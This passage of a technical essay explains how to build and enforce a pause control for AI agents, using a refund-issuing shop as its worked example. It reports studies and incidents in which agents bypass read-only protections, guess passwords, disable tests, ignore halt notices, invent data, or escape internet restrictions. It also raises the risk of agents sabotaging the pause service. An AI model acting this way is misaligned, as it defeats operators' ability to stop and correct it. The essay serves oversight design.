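after the operator presses the button. With a delivery delay of 2 seconds, a cache lifetime of 30 and a longest action of 8, the limit is 40 seconds. If each of the shop's 50 agents issues a refund every 20 seconds, about 100 refunds could go out in that time. At $40 each, that is $4,000.

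If a gate allows actions only while it holds a current permission, losing contact with the pause service doesn't keep the agent running indefinitely, because the gate blocks further actions once its last permission expires. A gate that allows actions until it receives a stop order will keep allowing them for as long as the connection is down.

*A* is the number in the formula that people are most likely to get wrong. If an approved refund can wait in a queue for an hour after the gate admits it, *A* is an hour. A tool that keeps running after its timeout, as Khan found in several agent frameworks, may have no known *A*. Cache times can also add up. If a regional server stores a permission for 30 seconds and the gate then stores the regional server's answer for another 30, *L* is 60 seconds. Writing a fixed expiry time into the permission prevents this, because copying the permission doesn't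 change when it expires.

The atomic version check described in the previous section removes *L* and *A*, leaving only the delivery delay. For refunds, the payment provider's processing time also remains, because the shop cannot stop a refund after sending it.

### What a shorter cache costs

A shorter cache lifetime makes a pause take effect sooner, but the gates have to renew their permissions more often. If a company has 60,000 cached permissions in use and each lasts 30 seconds, the pause service handles 60,000 ÷ 30 = 2,000 checks a second. If each lasts one second, the service handles 60,000 checks a second.

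| Cache lifetime | Checks per second | Longest time to stop (D = 2 s, A = 8 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 2,000 | 40 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 6,000 | 20 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 12,000 | 15 seconds |
| 1 second | 60,000 | 11 seconds |

The first reductions in the check interval add little load for the time they save. Going from 30 seconds to 10 adds 4,000 checks a second and makes the stop 20 seconds faster, while going from five seconds to one adds 48,000 checks a second and saves only four seconds. By then the 8-second action accounts for most of the delay, so the company would do better to shorten the action.

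The shop does not have this problem. Even if each of its 50 agents held a separate permission that lasted one second, the service would handle 50 checks a second, which one modest computer can manage. The shop could probably do without a cache.

Besides affecting traffic, the cache lifetime determines how long the pause service can be down before agents stop. Suppose each gate renews its 30-second permission after 15 seconds. Every gate then has at least 15 seconds left when an outage begins, so the pause service can restart within that time without interrupting any agent. With one-second permissions, a two-second restart stops every agent in the company. Renewing permissions halfway through their lifetime does, however, double the number of checks.

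Colyer (2014), in *Leases*, recommends Gray and Cheriton's paper for its simple formulas for choosing a lease term. The student notes give ten seconds as an example of a short term that the paper found efficient. That result was for file access on a 1980s research system, where the drawback of a long term was a delayed write. In the shop, a long term means refunds go out after the operator has pressed pause, so the shop needs to calculate its own term.

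A company can also combine the two methods. When somebody presses pause, the service sends every gate a stop order, which usually arrives in well under a second. If an order gets lost, the permission still expires on time. This makes the typical delay much shorter but doesn't change the longest possible one. OpenAI says it wants to bring its 35 seconds down to zero. To guarantee anything close to that, the engines would have to make a fresh check before every request, and a stop order would still take some time to arrive.

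### The case against failing closed

If every agent stops when the pause service fails, a bug in that service can stop all of a company's agents, and so can anyone who knocks it offline. Saltzer and Schroeder counted preventing people from using a system as a form of sabotage.

Google had an outage of this kind on 12 June 2025. Ventrata, a company whose service runs on Google Cloud, reproduces Google's incident report on its status page, *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). Requests to Google Cloud pass through a component called Service Control, which checks that each one is authorised and within the customer's quota. Two weeks before the outage, Google had added a new quota check to Service Control. Google released it region by region, but no policy yet used the new code, so the rollout never tested it.

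At about 10:45 that morning, Pacific time, somebody added a policy with blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds. The new code didn't handle blank fields properly, so in every region Service Control crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again.

Google's engineers found the cause within 10 minutes. The off switch they had built for the new code was ready to roll out after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. But one of the largest regions took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many restarting copies of Service Control read from the same database at once that they overloaded it. Google took about an hour to post its first public notice because the outage had also taken down its status page.

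BTW Media notes that the failure did not directly affect existing streaming and infrastructure resources. However, requests to many products failed, including the one that manages access permissions. Ventrata warned that web checkout orders and payments might not be going through. None of these customers had done anything wrong, and the check that failed was meant to enforce quotas.

Service Control failed closed because it crashed and could not approve any requests, not because Google intended it to. Afterwards, Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when one check breaks. Failing open makes sense for a quota, where some customers would use more than their share for an hour. It makes much less sense for authorisation, where it could show a stranger somebody else's files, and Google probably did not mean the promise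 to go that far.

A pause service could fail in the same way if a pause record with a blank field reached every gate at once. A well-written gate would treat the record as unreadable and refuse instead of crashing, but the whole fleet would still stop. The recovery could be as rough as Google's. If all 60,000 permissions expired during an outage, the service would receive 60,000 requests at once when it came back, as many as it normally receives in 30 seconds. If each gate waited a random time of up to 30 seconds before sending its request, the rate would return to about 2,000 a second.

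One of the remedies Google announced was to spread data around the world in stages, leaving time to spot errors. This doesn't suit a pause well, because a pause has to arrive everywhere as quickly as possible. The alternative is to keep the pause record simple, with a fixed format and a handful of fields, so that little can go wrong with it, and to use staged rollouts only for changes to the gate's code.

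Stopping an agent can also do harm directly, and may do more harm than letting it act. Suppose one of the shop's agents finds and cancels orders placed with stolen cards before the van leaves at five o'clock. If the pause service goes down at half past four and the gate blocks the cancellations, the goods go out to the thieves. Blocking an agent that reverses mistaken refunds can do similar harm.

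Failing open also has a serious problem when the system being paused is an AI agent, because anyone who breaks the pause service can cancel the pause. The agent itself might do this, given the sabotage in the experiments that Perez reviews. If the gate failed closed, an agent that broke the service would only stop itself. Agents could also break the service by accident, for example if 50 of them overloaded it by retrying refused refunds.

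### Choosing for each action

The shop doesn't have to make one choice for everything. For each kind of action, it can compare what happens if the gate guesses wrong. Let *H* be the harm if the action goes ahead during a pause, and *C* the cost of holding the action back when there is no pause. Let *p* be the probability that a pause is in force, given that the gate cannot read the record. Failing closed is the better choice when

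**p × H > (1 − p) × C**

or, put another way, when *p* is greater than *C* ÷ (*C + H*).

Suppose a wrong $40 refund loses the shop the full $40, while a delayed one costs it 50 cents in goodwill. Failing closed is better if *p*, the probability that a pause is in force, is above 0.5 ÷ 40.5, or about 1.2%. If the shop is paused for one hour a month, a pause is in force about 0.14% of the time, which seems to favour failing open. For a $2,000 refund with the same cost of delay, the threshold drops to 0.025%, which is below 0.14%, so the shop should fail closed.

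But 0.14% is almost certainly too low for *p*. It is correct only if outages and pauses are independent, and the same incident can easily cause both. An attacker draining the refund account has good reason to take down the pause service, and an operator who sees strange behaviour across the system is likely to press pause. If a pause is even nine times as likely during an outage as at other times, the small refund should fail closed too.

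The harm can also be hard to estimate. Nobody can unsend an email that contains a customer's medical details, and a rough guess at *H* may be far too low. It makes sense to lean towards refusing an action that the shop can't reverse, and towards allowing one that it can reverse if it can't make up for a delay.

| Action | If it goes ahead during a pause | If the gate holds it back for an hour | Choice |
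|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Nothing changes outside the shop | Customers wait for answers | Fail open |
| Email a customer | The shop cannot take it back | A late reply | Fail closed |
| Issue a refund | The money may be gone | A late refund | Fail closed |
| Cancel a suspicious order just before dispatch | Staff can reinstate the order | The goods may be gone | Fail open, and alert a person |

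Somebody has to write this list before an outage, and the gate has to store it locally, because a list kept in the pause service would be unavailable during the outage. Any action that isn't on the list should fail closed, because nobody has yet assessed the harm it could do.

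## What a refusal tells the agent, and whether agents obey it

When the gate refuses a refund, the harness should tell the agent that a person has paused the system. If the agent gets only a timeout or a generic "payment failed", it can't distinguish a pause from a broken connection, and the natural response to a broken connection is to try again or find another way.

### A pause that looks like a fault

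A timeout is the worst reply, because the agent can't tell from it whether the refund went out. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes tools that complete an action but return an error, so the agent retries and the action happens twice. Its remedy is to check the outcome before retrying. A refund that the gate refused was never sent, so there is no need to check it, but the agent only knows this if the reply includes it.

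Agents also tend to treat an unexplained error as something to fix. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, gave three recent models coding tasks that required a change to a read-only file. Each model bypassed the protection in 87 to 94 of 100 runs. When the project's instructions included a rule against changing read-only files, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never did this, while Kimi K3 still did it in 13 runs. The study put the rule in the instructions from the start, not in the error message, and used another language model to simulate the tool results. Still, the large drop suggests that agents often work around a block because they mistake it for a fault.

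Agents may retry more often when a block looks like an outage. In *Permission Denied* (2026), coding agents that hit a network block were refused 10.5 times per trial on average, against 1.4 for agents that lacked a privilege. The tasks also differed, so the kind of error may not be the cause. Retrying is a problem even if every attempt fails. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of bug reports, found that retry loops waste tokens and clutter the agent's context, which affects its later work. The shop chose a pause over a kill switch partly to preserve that context.

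People can make the same mistake. An engineer who sees 50 agents reporting "payment failed" may restart the payment software, which wastes an hour, or switch to a backup payment provider. If the gate doesn't cover the backup, refunds start going out again.

### Writing the refusal

*AC4A* (2026), an access-control system for agents, also tells agents when it denies their requests, so that they can respond appropriately. Its settings for what they do next include asking the user for permission, suggesting a workaround and retrying until permission arrives. None of these suits a pause. The operator doesn't want 50 agents asking for permission, and the pause should prevent workarounds.

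A refusal for a paused system needs eight fields:

| Field | What it contains | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| State | A person has paused the system, and this action did not happen | The agent treats the pause as a fault, or tells the customer that the money is on its way |
| Scope | Which actions and agents the pause covers | The agent gives up on work it could still do |
| Set by | The role of the person who paused | Staff don't know whom to ask |
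| Set at | The date and time, with the time zone | Nobody can tell a current pause from an old message |
| Reason | A code from a short, fixed list | Staff can't tell planned maintenance from an emergency |
| Who can lift it | One or more roles | People press a colleague who has no power to resume |
| Record identifier | The number of the pause record | Nobody can check the refusal or look up the details |
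| Instruction | Do not retry or use another route, and what to do instead | The agent falls back on its usual response to an error |

For a $40 refund on the broken kettle, the refusal might read:

```
State:        A person has paused this system.
              The shop has not sent this refund.
Scope:        Refunds and customer emails, for all 50 agents.
              You can still look up orders.
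Set by:       Duty operator
Set at:       4 December 2026, 14:10 UTC
Reason:       operator-request
Can lift it:  Duty operator or deputy
Record:       pause-8
Instruction:  Do not retry this refund or send it another way.
              Save a note of what you have already done for
              this customer, then end your turn. The harness
              will send you a message when work resumes.
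```

The instruction gives the agent something to do instead of the refund, which seems to matter a great deal. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (*Knowing When to Stop*, 2026) gave eight models software repair tasks and then broke the environment, for example by making the source folder read-only. When only outside help could fix the problem, the agents had usually seen enough to know this after seven or eight steps. They then made another 38.9 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of runs used all 80 allowed steps. Some agents guessed passwords or disabled tests.

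Chen and colleagues then added a tool for handing the task to a person and instructions on when to use it. The share of runs that used up the budget fell to 6.7%, and the share with an unsafe request after that point fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. The agents could already end a task and report it as unverified, so the explicit invitation to hand over probably made the difference. However, the smaller of two Qwen models handed over in only 19.7% of these runs. The handover notes almost always named the problem, but 35.7% of them left out part of the agent's progress. After a pause, the shop most needs to know which customers have already received their money, so the refusal message includes a direct request for this information.

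Some agents will retry a refused action regardless of their instructions. At one level of *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for payment authorisation, the policy denied every payment. The models made 9,385 payment calls in 4,960 evaluations, nearly two per evaluation, and none got through. The gate therefore has to keep refusing, however many times an agent tries.

The identifier matters because agents are poor judges of whether a notice is genuine. In *Compaction Laundering* (2026), agents obeyed a prohibition 92% of the time when it had entered their memory through a tool's output, and 98% of the time when it came from the user. A forged pause notice could therefore stop an agent that hasn't been paused, and a real one could keep an agent idle after the pause has ended. The harness can prevent both by checking the identifier against the pause record and sending a message when the pause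 ends.

### Web errors and pausable contracts

Web servers already have two standard replies for refusing a request temporarily. A server returns code 429, "Too Many Requests", when one client has sent too much, and code 503, "Service Unavailable", when the server itself is overloaded or down for maintenance. Under *RFC 6585 Additional HTTP Status Codes*, which defines 429, the reply should explain the problem and may include a Retry-After header stating how long to wait. IETF's *RateLimit Fields for HTTP* (2022) describes the same header for 503.

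Codes 429 and 503 suit a throttle but are misleading for a pause, because nobody can fill in Retry-After when a person decides when the pause ends. Many client libraries also retry both codes automatically, so the model might never see the explanation. Code 403, "Forbidden", is a better choice. ErrorLookup's *429 Too Many Requests* lists 403 as not worth retrying. On its own, 403 suggests that the agent permanently lacks permission, but the fields in the refusal can make clear that the block is temporary.

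Smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, come closer to what the shop needs. OpenZeppelin publishes code that developers build into their contracts, including an emergency stop called Pausable. OpenZeppelin's *Security* describes it as a way to suspend functions while a fix is pending. In OpenZeppelin's source code it works like this:

1. An authorised account pauses the contract. The contract sets a flag and logs an event called `Paused`, which includes the account's address.
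2. Anyone who then calls a guarded function gets a named error, `EnforcedPause`. The call fails as a whole, so no money moves.
3. When an authorised account lifts the pause, the contract clears the flag and logs `Unpaused`, again with the address.

A program that receives `EnforcedPause` can't mistake it for a network fault. OpenZeppelin's *Pausable* documents a version for the Stellar blockchain in which the error also has a number, 1000, so software can recognise it without interpreting text. The shop's gate should also use a fixed code, because the harness has to recognise a pause reliably even if the model doesn't.

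The error carries no other information, though. To find out who paused the contract, a caller has to search the log, which has no field for a reason. The error may be enough for a program that gives up, but an agent will try to work out what to do next. The scope can also be unclear when a contract has several pauses. Linea's *PauseManager*, for example, lets a function check both a general pause and one for its own type of operation. An error that said only "paused" wouldn't tell the caller which of the two to ask about.

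Pausing a contract that includes Pausable stops only the functions the developer has marked. The developer can forget to mark one, just as a developer can forget to wrap a tool.

### What the reason should leave out

The agent's job is to write to customers, so it may repeat anything in the refusal to them. It also reads emails from strangers, some of whom may try to get information out of it. If the operator types "refunds over $35 to accounts less than a week old look like fraud" and that text reaches a fraudster, they will know to stay under the limit by asking for $34.

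The reason should therefore leave out how the shop detected the problem, customers' details and any credentials. It should give the operator's role instead of their name, because someone who knows the name could call the operator and try to talk them into lifting the pause. Similarly, in OpenZeppelin's version of Pausable for Daml, another contract language, the person in charge of the pause discloses its state only to those who need it.

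A fixed list of codes helps an operator in a hurry choose what reason to give the agent. Munirathinam proposes codes for an operator's request, an anomaly, a change freeze, an exhausted budget and a suspected compromise, plus "other". Sending the suspected-compromise code is risky because the agent may be compromised. The operator can send "operator-request" instead, since it is true of every pause, and put the full reason in the pause record, where staff can read it.

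### Asking an agent to stay out

Even a well-written refusal might have no effect on the agent. Munirathinam tested whether agents obey a notice when nothing enforces it. A server shows the notice, one machine-readable line followed by a plain-English explanation, to any agent that connects. The notice can deny access, ask the agent to slow down ("throttle") or advise it ("warn").

In the first experiment, agents had to log in to a server and check its free disk space. Their login worked, and the only obstacle was a notice denying access to automated systems. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini each withdrew in all five runs, and Claude Code withdrew in both of its runs. Without the notice, the two OpenAI models completed the task every time. Munirathinam then told the agents that the owner had authorised the check. GPT-4o went ahead in four of five runs, while the other two agents still withdrew.

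A larger experiment covered five models, with 20 runs for each model and type of notice. When the notice denied access, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. These four models withdrew in 66 of their 80 runs, or 82.5%. Llama 3.3 70B registered the notice in only three runs and didn't withdraw in any of them.

A model that obeys the notice in all 20 runs might still ignore it about 17% of the time. At that rate, eight or nine of the shop's 50 agents would ignore it.

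The throttle notice had no measurable effect. The agents ran about as many commands with it as without it, and none mentioned slowing down. But the task gave them little to slow down. Gemini ran a single command in 19 of 20 runs, with or without the notice. A task with hundreds of steps would be a fairer test.

The warn notice asked agents to acknowledge it and continue. They continued, but none of them told the operator about the warning in any of the 100 runs. Llama had not registered the notice in 12 of those runs, so in the other 88 an agent saw the warning and didn't mention it. If the shop wants a person to see a warning, it should send it to them directly.

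### Asking a running agent to stop

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task proved harder. Munirathinam had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini run a health check on a server, looking up its disk space, memory, load and busiest processes. After the first or second command, the agent received a notice to halt. The notice came at the end of the command's output in 20 runs and as a message in the conversation in another 20.

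| Where the halt notice appeared | Agent mentioned it | Agent stopped |
|---|---|---|
| In the command's output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| As a message in the conversation | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Agents can evidently notice a halt without obeying it. Moving the notice into the conversation got all the agents to notice the halt but did not make them more likely to obey it. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the task, and mentioned the halt afterwards.

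This may be less defiant than it looks. The remaining commands only read information, and an agent that finishes two of them before reporting the halt may be wrapping up sensibly. Munirathinam's measure counts this as disobedience, which is right for the shop, since two more commands could be two more refunds.

The result also depends on the model. When Munirathinam repeated the test with the notice in the command's output, Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned it in 19 of 20 runs and stopped in 16, while GPT-4o-mini again never stopped. Gemini had been the least obedient of the four main models when a notice denied access, so a model's behaviour at login does not reliably predict what it will do halfway through a task.

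### Request against enforcement

Munirathinam then compared asking an agent to stop with having the harness stop it. The harness check, which scanned every tool result for the halt line, stopped all 120 runs, 20 for each of the six models. When the same models got the notice on the same task but the harness did nothing, they stopped in 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those were Gemini runs.

The 120 out of 120 result is true by construction, as Munirathinam points out. The harness never gives the model another turn after the halt line appears, so the model can't disobey. The result still shows that the code worked with the way six real models call tools, including when they make several calls at once. The harness also didn't stop any of the 60 runs that contained no halt line. But the test used simulated tools, so it doesn't show what happens to actions already in progress.

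Asking agents to halt, without enforcing it, worked in 28 of 120 runs. Across those 120 runs, agents made 195 further tool calls after the halt, and enforcement eliminated all of them.

A team that copies this design would be safer having the harness read the pause record directly. If the harness instead stops whenever a certain line appears in a tool's output, a customer could halt an agent by putting that line in an email.

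### When the tools refuse as well

Most of the models that Munirathinam tested are now old. The halt experiments also differ from a gated pause because the agents' commands kept working after the notice, so an agent could ignore the halt and finish its task. An agent that ignores the shop's pause only gets another refusal. Two newer studies tested agents whose requests failed.

Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested how the placement of an error message affects an agent's next action. In one version, the harness removed the failed call from the conversation and added an explanation to the user's earlier message. Llama 3.1 8B kept calling tools in all 60 trials, even when the explanation ended with "Do not call any tool again." When the explanation came as a new message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60 trials. The shop should therefore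 leave the refused refund call in the conversation and repeat the refusal in a new message at the end.

Woo and colleagues also ran a coding agent on six tasks that needed data from a service that refused access. With the ordinary error and a smaller model, the agent made 7.7 requests on average, reported the problem in 67% of runs, and wrote a results file with invented data in a third. With a larger model, it made 3.8 requests on average, reported the problem in 50% of runs, and wrote a file with invented data in half. With a new message that retrying wouldn't help and that the agent should tell the user, it reported the problem in all 12 runs after a single request each, and invented nothing. Six tasks is a small sample, but invented data is a serious failure. In the shop, an agent could record a refund that the gate had refused.

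*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested three coding agents on tasks in which the permitted route refused them and a forbidden one would have worked. The gate's refusal identified its source with code 403 and the text "blocked_by_gate". All 30 runs with the gate ended with the agent reporting the refusal, as did 14 of the 15 runs without it, so the gate made little difference to this outcome.

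Agents encountered Dhuri's gate itself in only 5 of 90 runs across three kinds of task, and all five involved OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. In four of them, the agent sent one forbidden request and didn't repeat it. In the fifth, it sent seven, some with different credentials. Naming the gate in that run led the agent to report correctly that a gate had blocked it, but didn't stop it from retrying.

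Once a gate enforces the pause, the refusal's wording no longer determines whether refunds go out through the routes the gate covers. It can still reduce wasted calls, keep agents from recording refunds that never happened and save engineers from repairing a working payment system. The best evidence so far for the first two benefits comes from Woo and colleagues' coding tasks, but those involved a lasting refusal of access. Nobody seems to have measured whether agents wait through a pause of several hours and then pick up the work correctly, or which of the eight fields matter.

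A refusal that names the pause might also prompt a few agents to look for a way past the gate, given the sabotage in the shutdown experiments and Kimi K3's attempts to work around a rule it had read. The shop could check this in a test system by sending half its paused agents the full refusal and the other half a plain "payment failed", while keeping the gate closed to both. It could then count each group's repeated requests, attempts by other routes and false statements to customers.

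## Who may pause, and how work starts again

The refusal in the kettle example listed a duty operator and a deputy who could lift the pause. The shop has to choose those people in advance, and decide who else may press the button and how much each press stops. It also needs a restart procedure, because the agents will have left some work half done.

### How much to stop

A pause can cover one agent, one tool, one job or the whole system.

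| Scope | When the shop might use it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | Agent 17 keeps misreading orders | The fault is in instructions that all 50 agents share |
| One tool | Refunds look wrong, but order lookups are fine | Agents keep telling customers that a refund is on its way |
| One job | A batch of refunds for a recalled kettle uses the wrong price | Another job uses the same price list |
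| Everything | Nobody knows the cause | Useful work stops too |

Raj reports that OpenAI's Control Room stops one job at a time. Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert told IT Brew that companies should divide their agents into small groups and give each workload its own identity, so that they can revoke its access separately. If the shop's 50 agents all share one login to the payment provider, revoking it stops them all.

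An operator who doesn't know the cause of a problem should pause everything and narrow the pause later. Working out which agent is at fault takes time, and refunds keep going out meanwhile.

Pauses can also overlap. Suppose the operator pauses all refunds at 14:10 and a reviewer pauses agent 17 at 14:20. If the system stores a single "paused" flag, lifting the refund pause also releases agent 17. Each pause therefore needs its own record, and the gate should admit an action only if no current pause covers it. The version number that the gate compares must increase whenever any of these records changes. As a side effect, pausing agent 17 forces the other agents to redo the preparation for any refund they had under way, which takes a few seconds.

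### Many people may pause, few may resume

Almost anyone on the shop's staff should be able to pause the agents, because a needless pause usually costs less than a late one. Suppose again that each agent issues a $40 refund every 20 seconds, and that a delayed refund costs 50 cents in goodwill. A needless ten-minute pause delays 1,500 refunds and costs $750. If one refund in ten is going to the wrong person, waiting ten minutes for a manager's permission to pause costs $6,000, and so does resuming ten minutes too early.

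Pausing also takes less knowledge than restarting. A reviewer who sees three refunds for goods that nobody returned knows enough to pause the agents. Whoever lifts the pause has to know that the cause is fixed and what work the agents left unfinished.

Anyone who can pause the shop can also disrupt it. An unhappy employee, or a thief with an employee's password, could halt it repeatedly. The shop can tie each pause to a personal login and withdraw the right from anyone who misuses it. Requiring a second person's approval to pause would delay the response to every genuine emergency. Requiring approval makes more sense for resuming work, when a few minutes' delay does little harm.

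Few people should be able to resume work, but at least one of them should be on every shift. If only the operator can resume work and the operator has gone home, a pause at six in the evening lasts all night, and staff who remember that will hesitate to pause the agents next time. The agents should never be able to lift a pause.

OpenAI describes a monitor for long-running sessions that can pause the session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. Another monitor, in its programming interface, can stop a conversation, and according to OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* there is no general way to resume it. Leaving the decision to the user is reasonable when the work is the user's own, but in the shop, the person most eager to resume might be the one who wrote the faulty instructions. The stricter design avoids this risk, but the shop would presumably have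 to reopen the customer's case in a new conversation.

### OpenAI's delay in September 2026

People with the authority to pause may not use it in time. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a deadline for the decision, which the company set in August 2026. When OpenAI's monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the same rule for training runs.

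This rule is sensible because it settles what to do when people are unsure. Without it, reviewers may let a run continue while they look for proof that something is wrong. It still allows a considerable delay. OpenAI aims to issue the alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so an hour could pass before anyone pauses the run.

On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no live internet access. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers stepped in three minutes later (吴, *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, 2026). But *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the run continued for about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI set a 30-minute deadline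 only for its highest-priority alerts, and this may not have been one. If it was, the run continued for roughly two hours past the deadline.

OpenAI said, as quoted by NDTV, that the run had not stopped automatically as expected, "leading to confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The reviewers may have taken the missing automatic stop as a sign that the run was allowed to continue. If so, having an automatic stop was worse than having none, because people relied on it after it had failed.

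The rule also involves three teams, and each could assume that another was handling the alert. The shop would do better to assign each alert to one person, then to a deputy if that person doesn't respond. It should also state in its written procedure that staff must never wait for an automatic stop. By November, OpenAI's monitor could send a command directly to Control Room to stop a job, as The Insider reported. This reduces the dependence on people.

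A thirty-minute deadline would be too long for the shop. When one refund in ten goes astray, the shop loses $600 a minute, or $18,000 in that time. A five-minute deadline would limit the loss to $3,000, and a needless pause costs only $75 a minute.

After the September incident, OpenAI widened the pause from a single run to all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said at the time that work would resume only after engineers had confirmed that they had closed the gap and testers had attacked the system again. Setting these conditions early is useful because pressure to resume grows as a pause goes on. Training restarted on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet.

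### Emergency stops on machines

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action be enough to trigger the stop, and that the stop override the machine's other commands. Where a plant has several stop buttons, people must be able to tell which machines each one stops. The shop's pause screen likewise needs to make clear which agents a pause will stop.

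A related standard, IEC 60204-1, covers the electrical equipment of machines and sorts stops into three categories.

| Category | On a machine | Nearest equivalent in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut the power to the moving parts at once | Revoke the payment credentials immediately, whatever the agents are doing |
| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cut the power | Let each action under way finish, then revoke the credentials |
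| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt and leave the power on | Refuse new actions, but leave the credentials in place |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1, depending on the hazard. Cutting the power at once can be dangerous, for example if a machine is holding up a heavy load. Leaving the power on is unsuitable for an emergency because a fault in the controls could restart the machine.

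The pause described so far is closest to category 2, since a fault in the gate could still let a refund through. The shop also needs a stop that does not depend on the gate, for when the operator no longer trusts it. If only the gate holds the payment credentials, the operator can have the payment provider revoke them. The agents then keep their conversations, but no new refund can go out.

ISO 13850 also separates resetting the button from restarting the machine. Someone must go to the button that triggered the stop and reset it by hand. This only permits a restart, and someone must then give a separate start command. If the reset alone restarted the machine, it could start moving while a worker was still reaching into it.

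In the shop, that worker's equivalent is an engineer correcting refund records by hand when a colleague lifts the pause. A third state, "ready", would protect the engineer. The operator first changes the record from "paused" to "ready" to warn everyone that a restart is coming, and later starts the agents with a separate command. A gate that allows actions only when the state is "running" needs no extra code to refuse them in the "ready" state. Buildkite's timed pause would not provide this protection, because it ends automatically when the time runs out.

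### Before the agents restart

OpenAI restarted its research gradually after the July incident in which its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. It had paused the use of its frontier models in research runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then restored code execution in a more limited and secure form and checked each workload. Some resumed under the new controls, while others needed further changes. Safety and alignment work moved to the new environments first. On 18 August, many workloads were still waiting, and OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it ran smaller ones to check the models' behaviour and its own safeguards.

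The shop can restart in a similar way:

1. List the in-flight actions. The gate's records should show which refunds it never sent, which ones the provider confirmed, and which ones it sent without getting a reply.
2. Decide whether to finish, undo or drop each action.
3. Recheck approvals that people gave before or during the pause.
4. Send any unfinished action again under its original key, so that it can't happen twice.
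5. Restart a few agents first, and add the rest in stages.

The list has to come from records of what the tools did, because a "paused" label proves very little. In its guide to misalignment monitoring, OpenAI warns that the `request_paused` field confirms only that the system registered a block. The agent may still have been running, and any earlier actions remain in effect. OpenAI tells developers to keep the tool calls and their identifiers, and to have the person responsible compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do.

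The shop uses that comparison to decide what to do with each action. It should finish a refund that it still owes and drop one that duplicates an earlier payment. Undoing a refund that went to the wrong person means asking for the money back, so a person should decide whether that is worth doing. OpenAI made a similar decision about its September run. Business Standard reports that the company chose never to resume training that model, even though the training had correctly penalised the behaviour.

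Approvals need rechecking before the agents restart because the facts may have changed. Suppose a reviewer approved a $900 refund at 14:05, and at 14:30 the operator corrected the policy that had allowed it. The approval is still in the queue and would release the money as soon as the agents restarted. Santos-Grueiro's collection of security advisories includes products with this kind of flaw. It's safer for the shop to cancel all the queued approvals and ask the reviewers again than to try to work out which ones the correction affects. With 20 large refunds in the queue, that takes a few minutes.

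### One refund, interrupted

The unique key matters most when a refund has gone through but the shop doesn't know it. Suppose the pause interrupts the $40 refund for the broken kettle at the worst moment:

| Time | What happens | What the gate's record shows |
|---|---|---|
| 14:09:57 | The gate creates the key `refund-7731-a` and sends the refund | Sent, no reply |
| 14:09:59 | The payment provider pays the customer $40 | Sent, no reply |
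| 14:10:00 | The operator presses pause, and the harness closes its connections | Sent, no reply |
| 14:10:01 | The provider's confirmation has nowhere to go | Sent, no reply |
| 15:00:00 | The operator begins the restart | Sent, no reply |

If the agent tries again with a new request, the customer gets $80. If the shop leaves the refund unfinished instead, the customer has the money but never gets an email confirming it. The customer may then write in again, and an agent that finds no completed refund may send another $40.

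The gate should first look up `refund-7731-a` with the provider. If the provider paid it, the gate records the payment and the harness notifies the agent, which can then email the customer. If the provider has no record of it and the shop still owes the money, the gate sends the refund again with the same key. Even if the lookup fails, resending with that key is safe as long as the provider still has the key on record, because the provider returns the result of the original request instead of paying again.

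This works only if the gate creates the key before the first attempt and reuses it for every later one. If the model generated a new key for each request, a retry would look like a new refund. Each key also has to identify a single intended refund, because a customer might be owed a second refund on the same order, which would need its own key, such as `refund-7731-b`.

Providers eventually delete keys, and some may do so after 24 hours. After a weekend-long pause, resending could pay the customer twice, so the gate has to look up the payment in the provider's records first. Many email services don't accept such keys, so the shop may have to risk sending an occasional duplicate email, which does much less harm than a duplicate refund.

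The shop could have avoided most of this trouble by letting the gate keep receiving replies during the pause. Recording that a payment went through changes nothing outside the shop. Khan found that some agent frameworks repeat earlier actions when a run resumes, so the gate should check keys even after an orderly pause.

### Adding agents in stages

Restarting one agent first limits the damage if the fix didn't work. In ten minutes, one agent issues 30 refunds. If one refund in ten is still wrong and somebody checks all 30, the chance of catching at least one bad refund is

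**1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%**

The same test would probably miss a rarer fault. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, the chance of finding a wrong one among 30 is about 26%. With ten agents running for ten minutes, staff can check 300 refunds, and the chance rises to about 95%. The shop could start with one agent, go to ten, and then restart the rest. These figures assume that faults occur at random and that the checker recognises a bad refund, so they are probably optimistic.

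### Cloudflare's kill switch

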